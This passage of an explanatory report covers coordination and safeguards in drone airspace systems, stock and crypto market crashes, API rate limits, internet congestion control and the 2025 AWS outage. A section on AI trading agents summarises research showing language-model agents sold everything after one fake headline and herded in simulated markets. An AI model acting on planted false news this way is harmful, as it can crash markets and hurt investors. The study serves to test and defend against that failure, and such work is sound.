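This is good evidence that rival companies can run the system everyday, but weaker evidence about safety. F3548 defines a conflict as an overlap between plans, which the software is designed to prevent. A count of zero therefore shows that the software worked as designed, but not how often drones strayed from their blocks or came close to each other. Even if there had been no dangerous encounters, 8,000 flights would be too few to rule out a rate as high as about one per 2,700 flights. The figures also leave out refused plans and delays, so they don't show how efficiently the companies shared the airspace.

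The system has since grown well beyond those two sites. CANSO's *Scaling up drone operations* reports that the system supported 500,000 US flights in the first five months of 2026.

### When a provider or the discovery service fails

F3548 uses a fail-safe design, in which a fault may interrupt the service but should not create danger. If an operator's provider is down, the operator can't activate a reserved flight, so its drone stays on the ground, just as a vehicle without a reservation waits at a managed junction.

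A failed provider can also hold up its competitors, because they need the version numbers of its flights before they can file plans nearby, and it may not respond. Although the providers are independent of each other, someone still has to decide when one of them has failed. A participant with special authority can mark the unresponsive provider as down, and the discovery service then restricts what that provider may do.

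Several organisations can each run a synchronised copy of the discovery service, and if one copy stops working, providers switch to another. *Discovery and Synchronization Service Architectural Notes* (Rios, 2024) explains that this design was meant partly to make the service robust and partly to avoid having to "pick a winner" to host it.

If every copy of the discovery service failed, no provider could prove that its information was current, so no new flight could get a reservation. Drones already in the air would still have separate blocks of airspace. But the service also tells providers whom to notify of a change, so a warning about a stray drone might not reach everyone who needed it.

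When a drone leaves its reserved airspace, its provider adds blocks that cover where it might go and notifies the providers of nearby flights. These extra blocks may overlap other reservations. Under F3548, each affected operator takes whatever action it considers necessary, and the standard doesn't determine which drone should move. If the stray drone doesn't return to its plan within a time limit, its reservation can't go back to normal and can only end. Operators need other equipment or procedures for last-moment avoidance, which the standard doesn't cover.

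Overload is a different kind of failure, because every part may be working. In Jessen's simulation, each accepted plan made other providers' information out of date and forced them to check again, up to five times. When the 40 plans arrived within 30 seconds, the slowest 5 per cent of checks took about 30 seconds or longer. Drones on the ground can wait that long, but the delay is more serious for a drone already in the air, which uses up its battery as it waits. It had 60 seconds to get a new plan before it had to declare a contingency and perhaps end its flight early, and the check alone could use half of that time.

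The simulation covered one scenario, used the laboratory's own version of the software, and did not let providers reroute flights or negotiate, so the 30-second figure is not a forecast for Dallas. Still, the version check itself causes the retries, and Jessen concludes that the system needs a way to take turns or prioritize urgent replanning. InterUSS is also testing the discovery service under load and considering a different way to keep its copies in agreement, according to Unmanned Airspace's *InterUSS focus group turns its attention to DSS performance and scalability*.

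### Europe's U-space

The European Union also wants several providers to compete, but gives public authorities a larger role. Its system, U-space, applies in airspace that a country designates for drone operations at scale. Certified providers serve the drone operators, and a common information service supplies all the providers with essential data about the airspace. Where a country has a single supplier of that data, that supplier is generally the national air traffic service.

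CANSO, the trade association for air traffic services, reports that this supplier may not also serve drone operators as a U-space provider, because that would effectively create a national monopoly. The rule reduces the risk that a company controlling information its rivals need could favour its own customers, as happened with airline booking systems. The US arrangement has no such separation, since the companies that compete for customers also developed the shared framework. It relies instead on joint hosting, common tests and FAA approval of each provider.

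The American discovery service shows which providers have flights nearby, while the European service mainly provides information about the airspace. U-space providers still need a way to compare flights. ASTM notes that European guidance lists F3548 as one possible way to comply with the rules, so both systems could use the same reservation method.

Europe has much less operational experience. Its aviation safety agency certified the first U-space provider, ANRA Technologies, only in 2025, and CANSO reports that Europe still has no designated U-space. Reinaldo Negron, Wing's head of drone traffic management, blames a top-down approach and says operators should start with existing standards and refine the rules as they go. Wing would benefit from lighter regulation, and most of CANSO's account comes from its interview with Negron. The American lead shows that an industry group can start quickly,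 but not that it will allocate crowded airspace fairly.

### The unfinished US rule

American operators choose whether to join the shared system. They also need individual waivers or exemptions to fly drones beyond the pilot's visual line of sight. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the industry trade association AUVSI, describes these approvals as a patchwork that has limited growth. In August 2025, the FAA proposed general rules for these flights (Part 108) and for certifying the providers of services that support them (Part 146). Over populated areas, drones would have to coordinate their plans with each other.

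Compulsory coordination could make flights much safer. ASTM estimates that checking plans in advance makes mid-air collisions between 100 and 1,000 times less likely, depending mainly on how many drones take part and how often they depart from their plans. If 95 per cent of drones take part and encounters are random, both drones are in the system in only about 90 per cent of encounters. Coordination can't prevent collisions in the other 10 per cent or so. A hundredfold reduction would require at least 99.5 per cent of drones to take part.

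Crewed aircraft don't file plans in this system, so the proposal relies on a right-of-way rule for them. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically would have to yield to drones in some circumstances. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and flights over the most densely populated areas. Pilots may find the rule hard to follow because small drones are difficult to see from a cockpit.

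The FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026. A later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. Congress set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final rule. The White House's regulatory office received the rule on 10 July and was still reviewing it on 3 December.

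## Stock and futures markets: the 2010 flash crash and later safeguards

Every trade on a stock exchange passes through a central arbiter, the exchange's matching computer, which determines who trades with whom and at what price. But the programs that send it orders belong to rival firms, and each program decides independently how much to buy or sell, and when. On 6 May 2010, those separate decisions sent US share prices down by 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes and back up almost as fast.

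### How an order book works

An exchange keeps the orders it hasn't yet matched in a list called an order book. Suppose buyers have placed these orders for a share:

| Price offered | Shares wanted |
|---|---|
| $50.00 | 200 |
| $49.98 | 300 |
| $49.90 | 500 |

If a program sells 400 shares immediately, it gets $50.00 each for the first 200 and $49.98 each for the rest. The matching computer fills the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest first.

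A market's depth is the number of shares that traders are offering to buy or sell close to the current price. Depth can vanish quickly because traders can cancel an order any time before it trades. If the buyers at $49.98 and $49.90 withdraw and the next one bids $45, the same sale of 400 shares lowers the price by 10 per cent. A crash can therefore happen without an unusual amount of selling.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

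In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates share trading and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures. Their staffs reconstructed the crash in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Their account starts with the E-Mini, a futures contract traded on the Chicago exchange CME and based on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Share prices had already fallen by about 4 per cent that day.

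| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 14:41 to 14:44 | High-frequency traders, who had been buying, sell about 2,000 contracts; the price falls by about 3% |
| 14:45:13 to 14:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls by another 1.7% |
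| 14:45:28 | CME pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 14:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then climbs |
| About 15:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund company's program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. That rule makes sense only if heavy trading means plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts very briefly, were passing the same contracts to each other, which raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep them. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If the fast traders then pushed the volume to 60,000, it would try to sell 5,400.

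By the time of the pause, offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level. The pause came from a CME rule called stop logic, which is meant to prevent a cascade of stop-loss orders (standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level). According to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011), traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the five-second pause but could not trade. This gave buyers time to return before the next sale moved the price.

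CME Group pointed out that the E-Mini and the share market had fallen almost in step until E-Mini trading paused. The E-Mini then stopped falling, while the share market, which had no equivalent rule, kept going down. CME was defending its own safeguard, and a single pause can't show what would have happened without it. Still, the comparison is unusually good because both markets follow the same index.

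The trouble in individual shares came partly from safeguards inside trading firms. Many firms' programs stopped automatically when prices moved sharply, so that staff could check for faulty data. This protected each firm but made trading harder for everyone who still needed to trade. In some shares the only orders left were placeholders that nobody had expected to use, at prices as low as one cent or as high as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities, made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) also slowed trading in some shares, but other exchanges kept trading them.

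### The dispute over what caused it

Duffy (2010), CME's chairman, told the Senate that the company's markets had "functioned properly". CME also played down the large sale. The 75,000 contracts made up about 1.3 per cent of the 5.7 million E-Mini contracts traded that day. According to the joint report's figures, the program had sold only about 35,000 of the 75,000 before the pause and sold the rest as prices recovered.

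Those figures weaken the case that the sale alone caused the crash, but not the case that it contributed. The same fund company had sold at least as many contracts in a single day during the previous 12 months without causing a crash. That earlier sale used methods that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

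*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined records of every E-Mini trade and found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. These traders normally hold few contracts and sell them quickly, which does little harm when other buyers are available.

A different explanation gained attention in April 2015, when the US Department of Justice charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with 22 criminal counts, according to Encyclopedia.pub. The charges included spoofing, which is placing orders one intends to cancel so that the order book appears to contain more sellers or buyers than it does. Sarao had placed thousands of such E-Mini orders shortly before the crash, and he later pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud. But he had used the same technique on many other days when no crash followed, so it is more likely that his orders worsened a fragile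 market than that they caused the crash on their own.

### Knight Capital: one faulty participant

The failure on 1 August 2012 began inside one firm, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces it to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

A technician installed a new version of the program on seven servers but missed the eighth, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new version reused the setting that had once switched on that function. Knight had also moved the counter that stopped the old function once an order was complete, and had never retested the function. When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for trades it had already made.

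Knight's faulty system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million. The fault also hurt other traders. In 37 stocks, Knight did more than half of all the trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

The exchanges matched these orders correctly, since each order was valid and an exchange could not tell that the customer's original order had already been filled. Knight could have told, because another part of its system had that information. Its software sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Staff then made matters worse by removing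 the new software from the seven servers that were working.

An SEC rule already required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders and excessive losses. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under that rule.

### Price bands and halts

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts or slows activity when a measured limit is crossed. After the 2010 crash, US regulators introduced one called Limit Up-Limit Down, which applies to each share on every exchange at once. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, explain how it worked in 2015:

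1. The system sets a reference price, based on the average price of trades over the past five minutes.
2. It draws a band around that price. For large companies the band was 5 per cent either way for most of the day and 10 per cent in the first 15 minutes.
3. No trade may take place outside the band.
4. If the best offer to sell stays at the bottom of the band for more than 15 seconds, or the best offer to buy stays at the top, trading in that share stops everywhere for at least five minutes.

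If the reference price is $100, nobody can sell below $95, so a trade at one cent is impossible. Brief errors need not stop trading either, because there is no pause if the price returns within 15 seconds. But the band moves with recent prices, so a share that loses 4 per cent every five minutes can keep falling without a halt.

A separate circuit breaker stops all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close.

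### 24 August 2015: too many halts at once

On Monday 24 August 2015, heavy selling around the world reached the US market as it opened. The worst affected securities were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and have shares of their own that people trade. Market makers, firms that continually offer to buy and sell, normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket. If the fund costs $49 and its basket is worth $50, they buy the fund and sell the basket. They need to know what the basket is worth to do this.

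NYSE used a partly manual process to open trading on volatile days, and by 9:35 that morning it had opened only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies, according to an SEC research note reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Pauses interrupted prices in other shares and in the funds themselves. Hedge Fund Alpha reports that many market makers stopped trading funds against their underlying shares because they lacked the data. The price bands were meant for trouble in one share, such as a typing error, not for hundreds of simultaneous halts.

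There were 1,278 trading halts that day, 1,058 of them in just 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Trading halted when prices were recovering as well as when they were falling, according to WisdomTree's *ETFs* (2016). For example, a fund with holdings worth $50 a share might open at $40 because few people were bidding. The 10 per cent band would let its price rise only to $44. If buyers kept bidding $44 for more than 15 seconds, trading would stop, leaving the fund underpriced for another five minutes.

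The halts were only one of the causes. The fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly, even though all Nasdaq shares opened on time. Gerig and Murphy, who worked at the SEC, found that the funds with the largest surges in trading were seven times more likely to pause than those with the smallest, and that the funds whose depth fell most were five times more likely to pause than those whose depth fell least. Selling and a lack of buyers therefore set off many of the pauses, which then made pricing harder.

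The market-wide circuit breaker failed to trigger because it relied on old prices. The official S&P 500 index used Friday's closing prices for NYSE stocks that hadn't opened yet, so it showed a fall of only 5.2 per cent. A calculation from current trades gave a fall of 8 per cent, which would have been enough to stop the market.

### The race to be first

Halts deal with rare emergencies, but Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that the ordinary rule for matching orders is itself a mistake, because it processes orders one at a time in order of arrival.

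Suppose a market maker is offering 200 shares at $10.01 when public news raises their value to $10.10. The market maker tries to cancel the offer while other firms try to buy. If ten rivals are as fast as the market maker, a rival's order arrives first ten times out of eleven, and that rival gains 9 cents a share, or $18. The market maker loses the same amount, although it was no slower or less informed than its rivals. To cover such losses, market makers offer worse prices to everyone.

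Firms therefore pay a great deal to be slightly faster. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) reports that one company spent $300 million on a private cable between Chicago and New York. The cable cut the round trip by about three milliseconds. Budish and colleagues found that the typical price gap between the E-Mini and a fund tracking the same index lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit from each gap hardly changed, so competition made firms faster without removing the opportunity to profit.

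Their alternative is a frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then matches them all at a single price. The market maker usually has time to cancel before the batch closes. But suppose the news comes too late for that, and two rivals each want 200 shares, one bidding $10.08 and the other $10.09.

| Possible price | Shares buyers want | Shares on offer |
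|---|---|---|
| $10.08 | 400 | 200 |
| $10.09 | 200 | 200 |
| $10.10 | 0 | 200 |

Supply equals demand at $10.09, so the higher bidder gets the shares at that price, regardless of which bid arrived first. The market maker loses 1 cent a share, or $2 in total instead of $18. A firm that is a tenth of a millisecond faster than its rivals benefits only when news breaks in the last tenth of a millisecond of a batch, or about one time in a thousand.

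The cost of the races was hard to measure at first, because an order book doesn't show the attempts that came too late. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) used London Stock Exchange messages that include those failed attempts. They found that shares in large British companies each had about one race per minute, usually lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. The average race was worth only half of the smallest possible price change, but they estimate that the total at stake in share markets worldwide is about $5 billion a year. They also estimate that ending the races would reduce what investors pay for immediate trades by 17 per cent.

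The main objection to batching is that it delays price discovery, the process by which trades bring new information into prices. If batches run every 100 milliseconds, an order waits 50 milliseconds on average. Few investors would notice the delay, but it would affect a program that trades related contracts on several exchanges. If only one exchange adopts batching, prices will move first on the others, and prices on the batch exchange may just follow them. The objection is therefore stronger when one exchange adopts batching alone than when a rule requires it of all exchanges.

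In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues also predict, based on their theory rather than a trial, that batching would make small flash crashes less likely because market makers would offer more depth. Batching orders every tenth of a second would have done little about a program set to sell 75,000 contracts in 2010, though CME's five-second pause worked somewhat like one long batch.

### Crypto exchanges without a common halt

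On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and prices fell in many markets. Cryptocurrency exchanges closed out more than $19 billion of traders' positions in about a day, according to FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025).

Many of the traders held perpetual futures, contracts on a coin's price with no end date, and had put up only a fraction of each position's value. Someone who deposits $1,000 to hold $10,000 of a coin loses the whole deposit if the price falls by 10 per cent. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains that exchanges stay solvent by closing such positions. But closing them means selling, which lowers the price and can wipe out the next trader's deposit.

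If the exchange can't find a buyer until the price has dropped by 15 per cent, the position has lost $1,500 and the exchange is $500 short. As a last resort, it uses auto-deleveraging, which forcibly closes the profitable positions of traders who had bet on a fall. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) finds that the exchange Hyperliquid closed about $2.05 billion of positions this way that day, and that it cut or closed a large number of accounts within five minutes. This protects the exchange at the expense of traders who made no mistake. Some held those positions to offset losses elsewhere and suddenly lost that protection. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) notes that two exchanges can cover the same shortfall but treat their customers very differently, depending on whose positions they close.

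No rule paused trading on all the exchanges at once, and prices on different exchanges diverged. The writer Molly White reports that the Cosmos token briefly fell from $3.90 to a tenth of a cent on Binance. USDe, a coin designed to stay at one dollar, traded at around 65 cents on Binance and much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Many products on Binance valued customers' deposits at Binance's own price, so its system closed positions that would have survived at other exchanges' prices. The price that triggered these closures was current but wrong, unlike the outdated index that prevented a halt in New York in 2015.

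A common halt might have given buyers time to return, but it would have been hard to arrange. These exchanges operate around the clock in many countries, and if only some of them stop, selling can move to the rest. Stock markets also strictly limit borrowing, which FTI Consulting counts among their protections, so the lack of a halt explains only part of the difference. CoinGecko reports that the largest exchanges were still blaming each other nearly four months later.

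### When AI agents react alike

Regulators now worry that trading agents built on language models will all sell at the same moment, without colluding, because each could reach the same decision separately. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned in April 2025 that advanced AI strategies could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. In April 2026 its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, told Parliament that the Bank was running simulations of this behaviour (Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026)). She was answering a committee that had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened. On 30 June she told a central bankers' conference that agents with similar training could "amplify volatility in stress", according to The Next Web (2026).

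*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support for this. The researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and compared the part of each decision that was not explained by the gap between the share's price and its true value. If models err independently, their errors largely cancel when many of them trade. The error variance was 0.021 for one model and would have been about 0.0026 for the average of eight independent models. Because the models' errors were correlated, the variance of the average could not fall below 0.010, however many models took part.

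More capable models behaved more alike. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to how similarly they behaved, so a market in which firms buy from different AI companies may be less diverse than it appears. The study tested only seven models, though, and the pattern could change as researchers test more.

Acting alike can make traders' prices more accurate or less accurate. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that prices followed the share's true value more closely as language models replaced random traders. But when they gave every agent commentary claiming that the true value was 25 to 30 per cent lower than it appeared, pricing errors in a market of only language models were five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. This was a harsh test, because the commentary was unanimous and told the agents to trade on the lower figure.

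*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested how easily false news could trigger a sale. Three language models each sold their entire holding after reading one fake headline, and did the same after reading the fake press release that erased $2.2 billion of Emulex's market value in 16 minutes in 2000. In a simulated market with 400 agents that decided in the same way, the headline caused a crash every time. Even without an attacker, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a simulated drop from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent.

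The price bands that US exchanges use for large companies did not trigger a pause in any of 300 simulations with the fake headline. Two other safeguards prevented the crashes: a halt that froze orders without waiting for the language model to respond, and fixed loss limits outside the model's control. Knight lacked this kind of loss limit in 2012. None of the 15 published trading-agent designs that Wang and Saxena examined described a halt that bypasses the model.

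In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions covering herding and correlated decisions by AI agents. The OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026) reports that the Bank is researching "kill switches" for AI agents. A switch for a single malfunctioning agent would address a failure like Knight's. Switching off many agents at once is riskier because some of them may be the only buyers left, as happened when firms' trading systems paused automatically in 2010.

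## Cloud services and APIs: quotas, retries and automatic back-off

An AI agent that checks a price, books a seat or runs code usually does so through an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that one program accepts from others. The computers behind an API can handle only so many requests at once. Most large services therefore depend both on the provider, which acts as a central arbiter and refuses requests above a limit, and on the callers, which follow a convention of slowing down when the service is busy.

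### Quotas set by the provider

The token bucket is a common way to limit requests. Suppose a weather service gives each customer a bucket that holds up to 50 tokens and gains one token a second. Each request uses one token. A customer with a full bucket can send 50 requests at once, and after that one a second. In t seconds it can send at most 50 + t requests, which is 110 in a minute or 3,650 in an hour. When the bucket is empty, the service refuses the request with error code 429, "Too Many Requests", and may state how long to wait.

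A simpler rule counts requests in fixed periods, such as 60 per minute. A customer can then send 60 at the end of one minute and 60 at the start of the next, so the service may get 120 within a second or two. Zuplo, which sells software for managing APIs, argues that fixed periods suit agents particularly badly. An agent may make 10 to 50 calls within seconds to complete one task and then make none for minutes. A limit high enough to allow the burst also lets an agent stuck in a loop keep calling at that rate. In a token bucket, the size limits the burst and the refill rate separately limits the long-run average.

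The provider also has to decide who counts as one customer. Many services count requests by network address. Azion's *API Security for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that sends three requests a minute from each of 20 addresses. No address looks busy, but the service gets 60 requests a minute. A quota for each account would count all 60. The owner could still open a second account, much as a bidder in a VCG auction can register two agents, so the provider needs a way to check who its customers are. Within one account, a runaway agent can use up the quota that its owner's staff need. A personal blog, tianpan.co (2026), recommends a separate bucket for each type of work, so that the agent slows down only itself.

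Quotas protect customers from each other, but they don't always prevent the service from being overloaded. If 1,000 customers may each send 10 requests a second and the service can handle 4,000, the provider is relying on most of them being inactive at any given time. When half of them send at their limit, the service receives 5,000 requests a second, even though no one has exceeded a quota. Waymo's remote staff had a similar problem during the San Francisco power cut.

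The arbiter can also fail. In April 2026, a faulty store of rate-limit data delayed jobs at GitHub. The company switched off the store and gave each customer's installation its own limit (GitHub, 2026). GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* describes a slower failure, in which defences against past attacks stay in place and start to block legitimate users.

### The congestion collapse of 1986

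The internet has never had an arbiter that grants permission to send. Data travels in packets, which machines called gateways pass from one network to the next. A busy gateway holds packets in a queue and drops any that don't fit in it. The receiver acknowledges each packet that arrives, and the sender resends any packet that isn't acknowledged in time.

This system broke down in October 1986, when the internet had about 10,000 users (ESnet, *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*). The data rate between two sites in Berkeley, California, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) traced much of the trouble to the senders' timers. Delays grow longer and more variable as a network fills, and the usual timer could handle this only while the network was less than about 30 per cent full. Above that,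 senders treated delayed packets as lost and sent them again. The extra copies lengthened the queues, which caused more delays and more copies. The result was congestion collapse, in which demand and retries are so heavy that little useful work gets done.

Jacobson's remedy changed the senders' software and left the gateways alone. Its main rules were:

1. Start with one packet and add another for each acknowledgement, which doubles the number in transit with every round trip.
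2. Measure how much the delay varies as well as its average, so as not to resend packets that are only late.
3. If the same packet has to be sent repeatedly, wait much longer each time.
4. Treat a lost packet as a sign of congestion and halve the number of packets allowed in transit. While nothing is lost, raise that number by about one per round trip.

Jacobson tested the fourth rule by having four pairs of machines transfer files across one link that could carry about 25 kilobytes per second.

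| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Packets sent | 11,000 | 8,281 |
| Packets that were repeats | 4,000 | 89 |
| Each sender's data rate (kilobytes per second) | 8, 5, 5 and 0.5 | 8, 8, 4.5 and 4.5 |
| Capacity lost | About 6 | None |

### Why halving leads to equal shares

The fourth rule is called additive increase with multiplicative decrease. Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, explained why it also tends to make shares equal. Suppose one sender uses 10 units of a link's 100-unit capacity and another uses 70. Both increase by the same amount until the link is full, and then both halve their use, which also halves the gap between them.

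| | First sender | Second sender | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 70 | 60 |
| Link full | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| After halving | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Link full | 35 | 65 | 30 |
| After halving | 17.5 | 32.5 | 15 |
| Link full | 42.5 | 57.5 | 15 |
| After halving | 21.25 | 28.75 | 7.5 |

Adding the same amount to both senders leaves the difference between them unchanged, while each halving also halves the difference. After six halvings, the initial difference of 60 falls below one unit. If the senders subtracted a fixed amount instead of halving, the difference would stay at 60. If they used percentages for both increases and decreases, the second sender would always have seven times as much as the first.

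Each sender needs to know only whether the link is overloaded, not its capacity, the number of other senders or what they want. Chiu and Jain proved that among linear rules using only that signal, additive increase with multiplicative decrease reaches equal shares fastest.

The proof assumes that every sender gets the signal at the same moment, which Gorinsky and Vin (2002) call unrealistic in *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms*. In Jacobson's test, two senders got little more than half the rate of the others. The machines receiving their data ran older software that delayed acknowledgements, so these two senders transmitted in bursts and lost packets three times as often. Equal shares may also be the wrong goal, since the rule does not account for urgency. The rule also divides capacity by connection, so a program that opens nine connections against a rival's one can get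 about 90 per cent of the link.

A sender that never halves does even better. Suppose two senders each have 50 units when the link fills up, and only one of them ever halves. The other has 62.5 units the next time the link is full, then about 72 the time after that, then about 79. If no sender halved, the network could collapse again. The rule fails one of Lewis's conditions for a convention because each sender would rather be the exception. It helps that most people use whatever rule comes with their operating system.

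Jacobson recognised that senders cannot guarantee fair sharing on their own, because only a gateway has information about all the traffic that meets there. Jacobson therefore thought gateways should next be made to drop most of the packets from any sender that took more than its share. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* describes later methods, starting with TCP Vegas in 1994, that treat growing delay as an early sign of congestion and slow down before packets are lost.

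### Back-off, and the gain from ignoring it

Programs that call APIs follow a convention called exponential back-off, which is based on Jacobson's third rule. After a refusal, the caller waits up to one second before trying again, then up to two, four and eight seconds, usually with a fixed maximum. The exact wait should be random. Suppose 1,000 callers fail at the same moment and the service can handle 200 requests a second. If they all wait exactly one second, they return together and most fail again. If each picks a random moment in the next eight seconds, about 125 arrive each second, which the service can handle.

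Jacobson argued that only exponential back-off would work, because an unstable network needs a response that grows as fast as the problem. In theory, even exponential back-off can't guarantee stability if the number of users is unlimited, but Jacobson considered it good enough in practice.

A caller that doesn't back off improves its own chance of being served and reduces everyone else's. Suppose 100 callers are waiting for a service that frees one place at a time. Ninety-nine have backed off and try once every four seconds on average, while the last tries ten times a second. The last caller makes 10 of the roughly 35 attempts each second, so it has a 29 per cent chance of getting the next place, while each of the others has a 0.7 per cent chance. If all 100 tried ten times a second, the service would get 1,000 attempts a second instead of the 25 it would get if they all backed off, and refusing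 them could take up much of its capacity. A provider can remove the advantage by deducting tokens for refused requests too, since a caller that retried this often would then keep its own bucket empty.

Retries also multiply when services call each other. If three services in a chain each make up to three attempts, a single request can turn into 27. A retry budget prevents this by limiting retries to, say, 10 per cent of a program's ordinary requests.

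### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing to other companies, disrupted services including the messaging app Signal (heise, *AWS Outage*, 2025). The fault arose when two of AWS's own programs, not AI agents, were updating the same records, and the repair then set off a congestion collapse (AWS, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, 2025).

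DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services need. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan for DynamoDB's entries in the directory, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies work independently so that if one fails, the others can continue. Shortly before midnight, two of them interfered with each other:

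1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays while applying it.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor quickly applied one of these and began to delete old plans.
3. The first Enactor, still relying on its original check, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which was now in use. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair.

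The first Enactor checked the plan's age only once, at the start, but it needed to check again at the moment of each change. The drone discovery service avoids this error by comparing version numbers when a provider files its plan. The clean-up program also lacked an effective safeguard against deleting a plan in use. AWS had added the extra Enactors for reliability, but they also made this conflict possible.

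| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:48 | DynamoDB's addresses disappear |
| 00:38 | Engineers trace the fault to DNS |
| 02:25 | Engineers restore the addresses |
| 04:14 | Engineers limit new work for the overloaded server manager and begin restarting it |
| 05:28 | New virtual servers can start, but many have no working network connection |
| 10:36 | The backlog of network settings clears |
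| 14:20 | AWS's main disruption ends |

Engineers restored the addresses in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted almost 12 hours more. The longest delays involved EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Its management software reserves each physical machine with a lease that it renews every few minutes. Renewal depends on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since midnight. When the database came back, the software tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. The work took so long that attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

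A made-up example shows why the manager couldn't catch up. Suppose it can process 100 leases a minute and each attempt expires after five minutes. It can finish a queue of 300 in time, but if 3,000 are waiting, it finishes only the first 500. Every attempt it reaches after that has already expired and gone back into the queue, so the manager stays fully busy without completing any more leases. AWS called this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. The engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted parts of the manager, which emptied the queues. Customers whose requests exceeded the temporary limit got an error.

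Automatic safety checks then made things worse. They tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, wrongly marked working equipment as faulty, and took it out of service. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 09:36, which brought the equipment back. Each removal was a sensible precaution on its own, but together they left less capacity for everyone, as happened when trading programs stopped themselves in 2010.

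AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the conflict. It also promised to limit incoming work based on queue length and to cap how much capacity a failed health check can remove.

### The load from AI agents

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that bots accounted for 57.4 per cent of web traffic measured by Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for millions of websites. Bots include search-engine crawlers and monitoring tools, so this figure does not show how much traffic comes from AI agents. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) calls agents the fastest-growing part of automated traffic. The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web* reports that agent activity grew by nearly 8,000 per cent in a year, but agents could still account for a small share of traffic if they started from very little.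 They may also be undercounted, because detection systems miss agents that browse like people (Fortune, 2026).

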